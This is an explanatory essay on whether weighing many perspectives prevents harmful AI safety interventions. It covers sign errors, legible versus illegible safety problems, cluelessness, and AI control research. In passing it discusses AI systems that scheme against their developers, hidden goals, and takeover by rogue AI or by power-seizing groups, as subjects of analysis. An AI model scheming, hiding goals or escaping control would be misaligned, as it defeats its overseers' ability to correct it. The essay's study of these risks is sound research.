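# Does weighing many perspectives prevent harmful AI interventions or favour conventional ones?

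## Cluster thinking, sign errors and the question between them

Cluster thinking means looking at a choice from several perspectives, noting which option each one supports, and weighing these verdicts while limiting how much any uncertain perspective can count. A perspective is anything that yields a verdict on the choice, such as expert opinion, the record of similar projects, a rule of thumb or a detailed calculation. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the idea in its *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* in June 2014. He contrasted it with sequence thinking, in which a person builds one explicit model, puts a best guess on each step and accepts whatever conclusion follows.

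Karnofsky was writing mainly for effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Some of them work on problems where feedback is poor, such as reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. A well-meant project there can do harm without anyone finding out. Cluster thinking might protect people from such projects, but it might also just steer them towards whatever is conventional.

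### Two ways to combine the same considerations

In Karnofsky's illustration, a donor chooses between Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B, which does basic research to make it more likely that humans eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each and then adjusts. She halves Charity A's figure because its costs may be higher than they look, and halves it again for doubts about the organisation. She cuts Charity B's figure by 95% because the calculation is so speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and by another 95% because charities like A have the better track record. Charity B still wins. The discounts leave a quarter of A's estimate and one part in 8,000 of B's, so B wins whenever its initial estimate was more than 2,000 times A's. A donor who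 counts everyone who might one day live on other planets can easily arrive at a higher ratio than that.

A cluster thinker has the same facts. The calculation for Charity A looks good and is unlikely to be badly wrong, so it counts heavily. The calculation for Charity B also looks good, but it contains so much guesswork that it counts for little. Charity A seems the better organisation, experts prefer it, and its class of charity has done well in the past. She trusts all three signals and gives to Charity A.

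Both donors used expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability, but they disagree about what to do with the result. The sequence thinker puts everything, including expert opinion, into a single calculation, where one huge number can outweigh the rest. The cluster thinker treats the calculation as one perspective among several. When a calculation is reliable enough, as in much of engineering, the two styles lead to the same decision. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, a more formal companion piece, Karnofsky described both styles as imperfect approximations of the best possible thought process.

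The distinguishing feature of cluster thinking is capped weight, a limit on how far an uncertain argument can move a decision, however large the claimed effect. Karnofsky's word for this in the GiveWell essay was "sandboxed". A cluster thinker gives a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. A simplified formula, which is not Karnofsky's own, expresses the rule. Let *v*ᵢ be the value of an action according to perspective *i*, negative if the action does harm, and let *c*ᵢ be that perspective's cap. The perspective contributes *v*ᵢ if *v*ᵢ lies between −*c*ᵢ and +*c*ᵢ. Otherwise it contributes *c*ᵢ, with the sign of *v*ᵢ. The cluster thinker adds up the contributions and acts if the total is positive.

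The cap on an argument depends on how certain the argument is. Karnofsky explained in the comments under the essay that a highly certain argument can matter overwhelmingly, a moderately certain one a lot, and an extraordinarily uncertain one only a little. Someone can also cap an argument without thinking it improbable. The donor who chose the vaccines need not believe that space colonisation is unlikely, and may have no settled view of it.

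A perspective's cap depends on its robustness, meaning how likely its conclusion is to stay the same after more information and thought. Robustness differs from precision, as when one assigns a 50% probability to a coin landing heads and a 50% probability to a charity failing for some unforeseen reason. The two numbers are equally precise, but a week of enquiry could easily change the second and would not change the first. Karnofsky admitted that his definition of robustness needed refining. The definition matters because whoever judges an argument's robustness also decides how much the argument can count.

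An outside view is a judgement based on expert opinion or the record of similar cases, made without tracing the causal details of the present case. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), complained that the term's meaning had expanded too far beyond forecasting from the frequency of similar events, and recommended dropping the phrase. The broader sense matters here because Karnofsky's cluster thinker draws on both experts and track records.

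Regression to normality means demanding stronger support for stranger conclusions. Karnofsky suggested treating it as one more perspective, roughly the view that conventional wisdom is correct and that what seems normal is good. He thought cluster thinkers often reason this way, though they need not. One could drop that perspective and still cap the weight of each of the others, so an objection to favouring conventional conclusions is not necessarily an objection to capping weights.

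### A grant that might do harm

Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund research on a safety problem that AI companies already recognise, such as how to stop their models from helping people build biological weapons. The experts it consults favour the grant, similar grants have gone well, and a cost estimate is favourable. Common sense also suggests that making a dangerous technology safer is worth paying for.

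On the other side stands one argument, which Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, put forward about work of exactly this kind. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to allow its deployment, while a legible problem remains open.
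2. Illegible problems do not hold them back in the same way.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.
4. The lost time may cost more than the solution is worth.

Dai concluded that, for anyone worried about human extinction or a comparable disaster, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

One reader questioned the argument's first step, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" episode involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another distrusted arguments that people should avoid an obvious improvement because others will respond badly to it, and replied with the maxim that "good things are good". Dai answered that people who make AI more powerful could defend their work with the same maxim. A cluster thinker at the foundation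 would probably side with the doubters on this decision. The argument has a contested premise, which lowers the cap on its weight, and a strange conclusion, so it needs more support. Four perspectives favour the grant, and the foundation makes it.

Defenders of cluster thinking usually worry about clever arguments for doing something drastic. In this example, the clever argument is for holding back, and the conventional perspectives support going ahead. A rule that keeps decisions conventional may therefore not keep them cautious.

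If Dai is right, the argument is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, called a crucial consideration, meaning one that would overturn a conclusion about what to pursue rather than only adjust it. Bostrom gives the example of a hiker in a forest with a map, a compass and a heavy load of water, who is fine-tuning the route and working out how much water to pour away to travel faster without running dry. The hiker then notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and all the reasoning that relied on it is worthless. The foundation's choices of budget and research team are like the hiker's adjustments to water and route, whereas Dai's argument, like the loose magnet, calls the direction itself into question. Dai's argument also goes further, because the hiker learns only that north is unknown,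 while the foundation is told that it may be heading in the wrong direction.

Such arguments can come in series. Bostrom described "deliberation ladders", on which each new crucial consideration reverses the previous conclusion. For example, a citizen decides to vote because it will help the better candidate, then to stay at home because one vote almost never matters, then to vote after all because a tiny chance of affecting millions of people is worth the trip. Bostrom saw no reason to think that such a ladder ends where the thinker happens to stop. Dai mentions a possible next consideration for the foundation, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: solving some illegible problems may first require solving legible ones, so work on the legible ones builds the knowledge needed for the others.

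### What counts as a sign error

If Dai is right and a foundation makes the grant, it commits a sign error, meaning it judges an action to be good on balance when the action is harmful. Refusing a beneficial grant because a bad argument made it seem harmful is also a sign error. An error of size is milder, because the research might achieve only a tenth of what the foundation hoped for and still make the world a little better.

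Statisticians draw a similar distinction, and their calculations suggest when sign errors are likely. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) re-examined a survey's finding that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Other research on sex ratios convinced them that any true difference was well under one point. Even if it were a full point, they calculated, a statistically significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the effect about eightfold on average. With a true difference of a tenth of a point, the sign would be wrong 46% of the time and the overstatement would be 77-fold. In a study with an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, a common standard in public health, only about one significant result in a million has the wrong sign. A later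 critique, *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, disputes the value of these measures for designing studies, but the lesson here is only that sign errors become likely when the effect is small relative to the noise, and that the same conditions produce large overestimates.

The parallel is loose, because nobody can run a grant a thousand times. Still, many grants have a modest direct benefit and large, poorly understood side effects. Bostrom gave the example of a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. If the list's main effect is to speed up AI slightly before anyone knows how to make it safe, it may have made the world worse in expectation.

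Whether an action is good on balance also depends on the alternative. Suppose the grant does 3 units more good than leaving the money in the bank, and a rival grant that would make an illegible problem legible does 10 more. The first grant is then worth +3 compared with the bank and −7 compared with its rival. Bostrom insisted on the second comparison when choosing between causes, because it is not enough that a project does some good. But a donor who misses a better option has wasted an opportunity, and calling that harm would make almost every donation harmful. The natural test for a harmful grant is whether it leaves things worse than if the foundation had kept the money. Even by that test, the grant changes little if another funder would have paid for the same research. The sign can also change over time, since, as Dai noted, work on an illegible problem can go from good to bad once someone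 makes that problem legible while others remain obscure.

A bad outcome does not prove that a decision was an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the runaway dies. Some philosophers judge acts by their actual consequences and hold that Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly. Others judge acts by their foreseeable consequences. In the same entry, Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger, and he could have noticed that it was rotten if he had been paying attention. Foreseeable consequences are the better standard for comparing methods of decision, since no method can use evidence that does not yet exist. By that standard, Bob made a sign error and Alice did not, because only Bob could have foreseen the harm. The foundation has read Dai's argument,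 so if the argument is sound, the grant is more like Bob's case than Alice's.

People find this standard hard to follow. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a classic experiment with 692 participants. Everyone read about a man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. Some then read that the operation succeeded, others that it failed. Those who read that it failed rated the decision to operate roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations worse, although the decision was identical. The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Stories about grants that backfired or bold bets that paid off are therefore weak evidence for or against cluster thinking.

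### The two answers

Karnofsky argues that cluster thinking protects against mistakes. A long chain of reasoning fails if a single link is wrong or missing, and capping the weight given to any one chain keeps such a failure from determining the whole decision. In the GiveWell essay, he argued that people who correct for overlooked factors will usually end up closer to normal behaviour, because those factors are more often reasons the plan would not work as hoped.

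In a comment on the essay, Robert Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinkers would fail less often but would fail where the stakes are highest, because capping an argument's weight does most damage when that argument really is far more important than the rest. Critics can add that experts, track records and common sense all tend to favour familiar options, and that their agreement is weaker evidence if they draw on a common source. Under Wiblin's conjecture, both sides could be partly right, because a method can reduce the number of sign errors and still allow the most harmful ones. Karnofsky did not accept that cluster thinking improves the typical result at the expense of the average.

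He recommended cluster thinking for the final choice but sequence thinking for generating and exploring ideas, and he believed the world had a greater shortage of sequence thinking. He also granted that regression to normality can encourage conformism with "highly problematic beliefs". He often felt that effective altruists regress to normality too little and that most people do it far too much. If so, advice to respect convention could improve decisions at a foundation run by effective altruists but worsen them at one run by almost anyone else.

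## What "robustly positive" means and how AI safety work can backfire

A foundation that fears sign errors will want to fund work that is robustly positive. Writers use that phrase for at least four different standards, and a project can meet one of them while failing the others:

1. Broad approval: most perspectives favour the project.
2. Agreement across distributions: the project has positive expected value under every reasonable assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes.
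3. Stability: the favourable verdict would survive more information and thought.
4. Non-arbitrariness: the verdict does not depend on arbitrary choices about possibilities that nobody has conceived.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, defends the demand for non-arbitrariness, the hardest of these to meet. He writes about unawareness, which means not having thought of some of the possibilities that matter to a decision.

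Suppose campaigners ask a foundation to support a law that would let only a few licensed companies train the most powerful AI models. The experts the foundation consults like the law, licensing has worked in other dangerous industries, a cost estimate looks good, and tight control of a dangerous technology seems like common sense. One argument against the law is that the licensed companies might become powerful enough to dominate everyone else, but the foundation finds this speculative and limits how much weight it gets. Since the other considerations all support the campaign, a cluster thinker would fund it.

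Whether the law has positive expected value depends on the probability, *L*, that people lose control of AI. Suppose the law would cut *L* by a tenth but add one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad seizure of power by people. It would then lower the total risk by 0.1*L* − 0.01. That is a reduction of four percentage points if *L* is 50%, but an increase of almost one point if *L* is 0.1%. The law lowers the total risk only if *L* is above 10%. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has said that similarly well-informed people give estimates ranging from 0.1% to 50%. Unless someone can show that every estimate below 10% is unreasonable, the campaign does not have agreement across distributions.

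Cluster thinking has a better claim to stability, because it favours robust perspectives and limits the weight of the others. But this only makes the foundation's own decision hard to shift, and a decision is stable in the relevant sense if a better-informed judge would still agree with it. If a year of research put *L* at 3%, the law would be harmful in expectation, even if experts, precedent and common sense all still favoured it.

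The foundation's perspectives all deal with outcomes that somebody has thought of. To judge the law's total effect, the foundation must also assume something about the outcomes nobody has imagined, perhaps that the good and bad ones cancel out. Consulting a fifth or sixth perspective gives no reason for that assumption, so it remains arbitrary. Broad approval alone therefore does not give the protection against mistakes that Karnofsky hopes for.

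### How a safety project can do harm

In the October 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who joined the AI company Anthropic that year, described several ways safety work can backfire. His main example was alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. He chose it because it "seems really nice".

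A technique for catching an AI that schemes against its developers may work fairly well but still convince people that they have solved more of the problem than they have. They then move on, and the unsolved part causes harm. The researchers may never find out. In *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, Luc Brinkman and colleagues (2026) call this hidden failure. A project can have users, citations, funding and the approval of all the researchers' friends, yet do no good or make things worse. A cluster thinker would look at these same signals to judge a track record, so collecting more of them is little help.

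A project can also displace a better one. Karnofsky imagined research that excites people so much that they try it instead of another approach, and it then fails where the other would have worked. Suppose approach A has a 30% chance of working, approach B has a 35% chance, and the field will pursue only one of them. A gifted team that draws the field from B to A lowers the chance of success by five percentage points, although A would be well worth funding if B did not exist. The world would have been better off if the team's funder had kept its money. If the team thought that A had a 40% chance, overestimating the size of A's benefit led it to mistake a harmful project for a beneficial one. DiGiovanni has made the general point that, once a project's effect on other people's work is counted, learning that its benefits are smaller can change the assessment of the project from positive to negative.

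Alignment work can be dangerous even when it succeeds. Wiblin suggested during the interview that a group might use alignment techniques to direct AI systems more reliably and then seize power, and Karnofsky agreed. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, has written about how this could happen. In one of her scenarios, which she discussed with 80,000 Hours, an intelligence explosion puts one company's AI far ahead of everyone else's, and the company's executives come to dominate the United States and eventually the world.

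Karnofsky thought human rulers might be more likely than AIs to inflict suffering on purpose. If so, even a small shift towards the wrong rulers could outweigh a large benefit. In DiGiovanni's example, a project moves ten percentage points of probability from takeover by rogue AI to control by benevolent people, and one point from rogue AI to control by malevolent people. The project does more harm than good if control by malevolent people is worse than rogue AI by more than ten times as much as control by benevolent people is better.

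The effects of security work can also be ambiguous. Some researchers hope that the United States and China will avoid a military AI race because each will fear that the other has secretly tampered with its models. Better protection against sabotage would remove that fear. Karnofsky allowed that the fear could prevent a race, but he found it just as easy to imagine governments racing despite suspecting sabotage, because they expect their rivals to take the same risk.

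Safety work can also do harm in more ordinary ways, such as when someone does excellent work but annoys an influential person at the wrong moment. Karnofsky thought this risk was greater in AI than in global health, because nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, while in AI there is usually a coalition working for the exact opposite of whatever one is trying to do. Wei Dai argues that solving visible safety problems can also lead to earlier deployment.

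### Losing control or concentrating power

The imaginary licensing law has a parallel in a real dispute about how many companies or governments should build the most powerful AI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who was then interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the dispute to 80,000 Hours in November 2025. People who fear an AI catastrophe often prefer few developers, because two leading companies are easier to monitor than ten and can more easily agree to be careful. High training costs already push the industry toward fewer developers, and strict rules can protect the leading companies from competition.

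Toner saw the logic of this but thought its supporters had not answered the question "Then what?" If their plan works and the world avoids the worst outcomes, a very small group of people will hold an extremely powerful technology. In her reading of history, small groups with that much power have usually been bad for everyone else.

She described her view as the more pessimistic one, because both dangers might be high and she doubted that either concentrating power or letting everyone build whatever they like was the solution. Wiblin explained that the two camps find it hard to agree because someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50% will accept concentrated power as a sad necessity, while someone who puts it at 0.1% will think the same policy creates far more risk than it removes. Discussion sometimes brings the estimates closer, but people have not converged.

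Toner and Wiblin therefore looked for measures that would help with one danger without worsening the other. Toner suggested more disclosure by AI companies, more technical expertise in government, better defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks, and more research into how AI systems work. Wiblin thought most technical safety research also qualified. For example, a method for detecting hidden goals in a model could find both goals that emerged by accident in training and loyalties that someone had planted to seize power.

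That is a good argument for tools that inspect AI systems, but it is less convincing for tools that steer them, because a tool that makes an AI reliably do what its owner wants will help any owner, including a would-be dictator. Wiblin himself had raised that worry when he spoke to Karnofsky.

In the Karnofsky interview, Wiblin also suggested preparing policies for both dangers and choosing between them later, when it is clearer which danger is greater. Karnofsky replied that option value is "kind of a bad concept" in policy. A charity or company that keeps its options open will make the later choice itself, but someone who helps give a government a new power cannot know who will be in office later or what they will want to do with it. Karnofsky thought almost anything that touches policy either centralises or decentralises power, and so has a chance approaching 50% of doing harm. Even alignment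 research has some of this uncertainty, since its progress affects what policymakers think is possible.

### Karnofsky's odds

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone doing well-defined safety work could be about 60% confident of doing good, with a 40% chance of neutral or harmful results, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were worse than 51 to 49. He said people always tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are, and that the more they learn about the considerations they had missed, the closer the odds will come to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny positive number.

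Karnofsky's reasons went beyond the practical ways of backfiring. Most people who enter AI safety hope to improve the future over billions of years, and he thought that anyone confident of doing that was mistaken. Humanity might build AIs with better values than its own and control them forever, or a wiser civilisation might care much more about preventing suffering than people do now. He thought nobody should feel sure about such questions, though he did not claim that either possibility was likely.

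A simple model, which is not Karnofsky's, shows how undiscovered considerations could push the odds that today's conclusion is right towards even. Suppose that *n* considerations remain undiscovered and that each has the same independent probability *q* of reversing the conclusion. Today's conclusion will match the final one if the number of reversals is even, which has probability ½[1 + (1 − 2*q*)ⁿ]. If each consideration has a 20% chance of reversing the conclusion, this probability is about 54% with five undiscovered considerations and 50.3% with ten. It stays above 50% as long as *q* is below one half.

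Wiblin was more confident about the nearer future. He put the odds that today's work in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) will seem to have helped, looking back in 20, 30 or 50 years, at about 60 to 40, though he added that most of it will probably make no difference. Karnofsky accepted that 60 to 40 is more reasonable for smaller goals. But he did not think small goals drew most people to AI, and he suggested that someone who wants "a small-scope, robustly positive impact" should consider farm animal welfare or global poverty. He said the odds for malaria nets would also be close to 50-50 if one counted their effects on all future generations. Much of the gap between Karnofsky's and Wiblin's estimates comes from how far ahead each was looking, so they disagree less than it might appear.

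A project that is only slightly more likely to do good than harm can still be justified if enough is at stake. Suppose that success would do as much good as failure would do harm, and call that amount *M*. A project with probability *p* of doing good then has an expected value of (2*p* − 1)*M*, which is 0.02*M* at 51% and 0.2*M* at 60%. The project at 51% therefore needs ten times the stakes to be worth as much. Karnofsky reasoned along these lines. He still considered AI probably the most important problem to work on, but he did not think it better than other causes by orders of magnitude, because he was unsure whether the work would do good or harm. He also thought that doubling all safety work at once was more likely to do good than one person's choice of project.

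Brinkman and colleagues paraphrase Karnofsky as giving a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. The interview does not support that figure, because Wiblin's question grouped neutral results with harmful ones, so the chance of actual harm could be much lower. In any case, the odds are one experienced person's impression, and nobody has results to check them against. A reader of Brinkman and colleagues pointed out that it would be hard to tell whether such a small ε is even positive.

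### How often signs have flipped

If ε is too small to measure directly, we might still learn from similar past judgements how often confident people get the sign wrong. DiGiovanni thinks this history is discouraging, because people trying to do good on the largest scale have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, and so are probably missing others now.

DiGiovanni gives several examples of actions that seem good but may do harm. Warning the world about dangerous AI may have encouraged people to found the companies that are now racing to build it. Persuading people to eat less beef may increase animal suffering if they eat chicken instead, because many more animals must be farmed for the same amount of meat. Faster technological progress has mostly been good for humans, but it looks worse if its main effect now is to leave less time to make AI safe. DiGiovanni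 also borrows a thought experiment from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill about altruists in the Middle Ages who care about the distant future. These altruists would probably have overlooked the benefits of science and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence.

The examples show that signs can flip but not how often they do, because DiGiovanni chose them for having flipped. Estimating a rate would require a list of all the confident judgements altruists have made, including those that held up. Neither DiGiovanni nor his critics provide one.

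When DiGiovanni took questions on his argument in 2026, a participant asked for the clearest case in which people had been confident about whether an intervention did more good than harm, learned something new, and become confident of the opposite. The participant doubted that the usual examples qualified. Bostrom had written about "attention hazards" in 2011, and in 2015 someone had told the participant that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, was doing net harm for that reason. People had been discussing the problem of replacing large animals with small ones since about 2007. On this account, people had thought of the risks but misjudged them, which is ordinary error rather than unawareness.

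The participant also thought that surprising new ideas had stopped appearing. Effective altruists used to talk a lot about finding new crucial considerations, but their discussions were now mostly more precise versions of the ones they had in 2016. The participant granted that effective altruists might be bad at this kind of research, or that the next big surprise might not have come yet.

In *Quotes*, a collection of passages on backfiring from the Karnofsky and Toner interviews and from Dai, DiGiovanni acknowledges that people already knew about nearly all of these effects. He replied to the participant that people knew only in general terms that their work might backfire, and that they arguably gave the risk too little weight because they had not pictured the specific ways it could happen. He counts such cases as evidence for his argument.

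The reply is a fair warning to a foundation that thinks listing possible harms is enough to deal with them. A foundation can list "false reassurance" without knowing how it would arise in its own case. But the reply also weakens the argument from history. If people misjudged a risk they already knew about, more careful study might have corrected them, which is a reason to study harder before giving up on judging. The quiet years since 2016 are hard to interpret, because we would expect them both if nearly all the important considerations had been found and if people had stopped looking.

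Another participant thought that effective altruism was too young to be informative and proposed looking back a thousand years. Alchemists seeking eternal life helped to discover gunpowder, and they could hardly have foreseen modern warfare. The first participant was not persuaded, because research on how long the effects of historical events last generally finds them weaker than people imagine.

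### The case for suspending judgement

DiGiovanni's argument also has a part that does not depend on history. It concerns impartial altruism, which means giving equal weight to everyone whom an action may affect, wherever and whenever they live. In *Cluelessness* he builds the argument from three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
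2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no reason to expect the ideal reasoner to favour either action.
3. For any two actions, people's understanding of the total consequences is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any action to any other. DiGiovanni means that the actions cannot be compared, not that they are equally good. If two actions were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice, but when two actions cannot be compared, a slight improvement does not settle which is better. He therefore gives each action a range of expected values, one for every defensible way of filling in the gaps in what people know. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher whichever way the gaps are filled in.

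DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which is research into monitoring and restricting AI systems that may have bad goals. In one set of guesses, the research lowers the probability of a rogue AI future by two percentage points. One point goes to control by benevolent people, a tenth of a point to control by malevolent people, and the remaining nine tenths to all other outcomes. On his scale, the rogue AI future is worth 0.7, malevolent control −0.2, and all other outcomes 0. The research then has a value of +0.0058 if benevolent control is worth 2, but −0.0122 if benevolent control is worth only 0.2.

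Many people will think it absurd to rate a future run by rogue AI so highly, but the sign can also change when the rating is lower. In another set of guesses, that future is worth 0.1, benevolent control 0.6 and everything else −0.2, and the research takes 0.2 percentage points of probability from rogue AI. If all of that goes to benevolent control, the research is worth +0.0010. If only a fifth does and the rest goes to everything else, it is worth about −0.0003. The arithmetic shows that the sign can depend on guesses, but not that the guesses are equally defensible, which is what the critics mostly dispute.

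One common response is that the unknown effects cancel out, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consideration should change what a person expects of those still undiscovered, and there is no reason for the changes to balance exactly. Another response is that people's best guesses are at least slightly better than chance, and a slight advantage is enough to act on. In the simple model above, this means assuming that *q* is below one half. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can assume this, because people do not discover considerations at random. They find what interests them and what their friends are discussing, so the considerations they have missed could lean heavily the other way.

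The researcher Richard Ngo has objected that people have the same gaps in understanding when they make everyday decisions, yet are not clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that understanding is too coarse once the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about the missing details. He thinks deciding whether to eat a sandwich clearly doesn't depend on such choices, but deciding how to improve the whole future does. At least one critic thinks the boundary between these cases is too blurred to support such a sweeping conclusion, and argues that some actions must avoid the problem, if only in contrived situations.

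The main objection to complete cluelessness in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* is that if nobody can compare any two actions, nobody can say whether it is better to learn more before acting. Learning helps with almost any goal, and so does what DiGiovanni calls low-footprint capacity building, such as saving money, getting to know a few influential people with similar priorities, and doing research and sharing it selectively. If a person could in principle reach a position from which some projects are clearly better than others, steps towards that position ought to be better than acting at random.

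DiGiovanni had already considered this, suggesting that someone who spends an evening thinking about robustness may come to see different projects as promising and attempt a worse one than they otherwise would have. The reply is that learning can go wrong like this in any field, yet people reasonably go on learning, and they can usually trust their future selves, who are similar enough to them. The reply comes with concessions. On some theories that use ranges of probabilities, new information can widen the range, and a person may even pay to avoid free information. Real learning also takes time that could go to something else. Even so, the objection seems strong for one person's quiet study, but it gives much less support to recruiting a movement or campaigning for a law, because those change what many other people do.

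DiGiovanni points out that people who suspend judgement would still have reasons to act, because honesty, compassion and other values still apply. He also notes that if his argument fails, what people should do depends on where it fails. Someone who thinks it reasonable to ignore the effects they cannot judge should probably favour causes with near-term benefits, while anyone who insists on making a best guess about everything should take even the strangest considerations into account.

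The argument led Jesse Clifton to step down in January 2025 as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, according to the centre's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Clifton explained that over the previous year or so he had become increasingly convinced that people cannot tell whether such work reduces or increases expected suffering, so it made no sense for him to lead the centre. He moved partly into animal welfare grantmaking, though he was not sure that this avoided the problem. The other members of the centre's conceptual research team, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view. The rest of the staff and the board had not, and the centre has continued its work.

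DiGiovanni has also applied his argument to cluster thinking. He objects that judging some models more robust than others only ranks them, and that even the best may be too incomplete to determine whether a project would make the future as a whole better or worse. He objects in the same way to relying on methods that worked in the past, because they worked on smaller and more familiar problems.

A foundation might answer that it only wants the next few decades to go well, which is the kind of goal for which Karnofsky found 60 to 40 more reasonable. DiGiovanni would object that if AI packs a century of change into a few years, a project with a ten-year goal may have to work through as many unfamiliar developments as a project begun in 1900 with a goal for 2000.

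## The case that many perspectives prevent sign errors

A defender of cluster thinking need not claim that anyone can foresee all the effects of an action. It is enough if people's mistakes lean in a predictable direction, and if experts, track records and common sense lean the other way. Karnofsky gave several arguments of this kind in his GiveWell essay. Put together, they run as follows:

1. One missing or misjudged step can reverse the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning.
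2. Such mistakes flatter unusual actions more often than ordinary ones.
3. Expert opinion and common-sense morality predict which way the arguments nobody has considered would point.
4. Capping the weight of uncertain arguments therefore blocks more harmful actions than good ones.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second and third could easily be false, and the fourth follows from them only with a further assumption about how many strange proposals are good.

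### One bad link

Karnofsky's example of a fragile chain is cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together justify signing up, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. Their product is between 0.1% and 11%, which may be good enough for someone who badly wants a second life. But if one of the ten really deserved a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of revival would fall by a factor of at least 50,000, and the fee would buy almost nothing. An eleventh condition that Hanson had not thought of could lower the chance just as much.

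A weak link in a chain of steps shrinks the expected benefit towards zero, but it makes a good action bad only if the action also does some harm that doesn't depend on the chain. Suppose a plan does 5 units of harm for certain and 100 units of good if five steps all succeed, each with an 80% chance. The expected benefit is about 33, so the plan is worth about +28. If the planner has overlooked a sixth step with a 10% chance, the expected benefit drops to about 3 and the plan is worth roughly −2. Without the certain harm, the plan would still be worth about +3 despite the oversight.

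The first premise is a reason to be wary of any long argument, including one against taking an action. Dai's case against funding research on legible safety problems, for example, has several steps, and a mistake in one of them would make the grant look worse than it is.

Karnofsky argued that a sequence thinker can't reliably allow for weak links by discounting her estimates, because the judgement that produced the estimate also chooses the discount. He imagined a man who knows he is drunk and has worked out that jumping from a height has a very high expected value. If the man cuts the estimate by 90% to allow for his drunkenness, he has chosen that figure while drunk, and a large enough imaginary payoff will still favour jumping. If he instead sets an absolute limit on how much any such argument can count, his ordinary reluctance will keep him from jumping, however high the estimate. Karnofsky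 thought the same applied to a young child with a clever plan and, to some degree, to nearly everyone. He warned that people easily overrate their own rationality, especially when they judge it by how well they pick apart what others say rather than by whether they achieve their goals.

Unlike the drunk, a foundation's staff may not know that their judgement is impaired or which option is safe. They also have to judge how robust each argument is, although the cap is meant to protect against errors in that same judgement. In the comments under the essay, Helen Toner asked how to tell a person who is weighing many perspectives from one who is rationalising, since both will respond to a refuted argument by producing another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook each for the other. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at GiveWell, was at least as worried about rationalising himself, because if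 he had ten arguments for a view and lost one, he could tell himself that he had nine left. A partial remedy is to set the caps before a tempting argument comes along.

Karnofsky also appealed to forecasting, where successful systems combine several models and limit the weight of any single one. This supports capping less than one might think. Suppose four models put the value of an action at −1 and a fifth puts it at +1,000,000. The average is about +200,000, so anyone who averages the models and maximises expected value will take the action because of the fifth model alone. The median is still −1. Combining models protects against this only if it also limits the influence of outliers, which Karnofsky noted forecasters commonly do. He wrote that if one component of a quantitative system disagreed with the others by a factor of ten billion, it would probably contain a coding error. That is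 a reason to distrust huge numbers, but an action's estimated value can have the wrong sign even when all the numbers are modest.

### Which way the mistakes lean

Karnofsky thinks planners mostly overlook reasons for failure. They also overestimate the chances that the steps they do consider will succeed. Both mistakes make new plans look better than they should compared with proven ones.

The way people choose projects adds to the problem. Someone who ranks many projects and picks the top one will usually have overestimated its value, and the risk is greatest for projects that are hard to assess. A contributor to the forum discussion *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worried about this when comparing AI safety research with cash transfers to poor people, because the short-term benefits of cash transfers are much better understood. The contributor drew on a 2012 paper by Denrell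 and Liu, which argued that the top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance is a sign of unreliability.

A standard statistical model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose projects' true values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 100, and estimates have a typical error of 50 for familiar projects and 200 for strange ones. If one project of each kind has an estimate of +50, the best guess after allowing for error is +40 for the familiar project and +10 for the strange one. The familiar project has a 19% chance of being harmful, and the strange one has a 46% chance.

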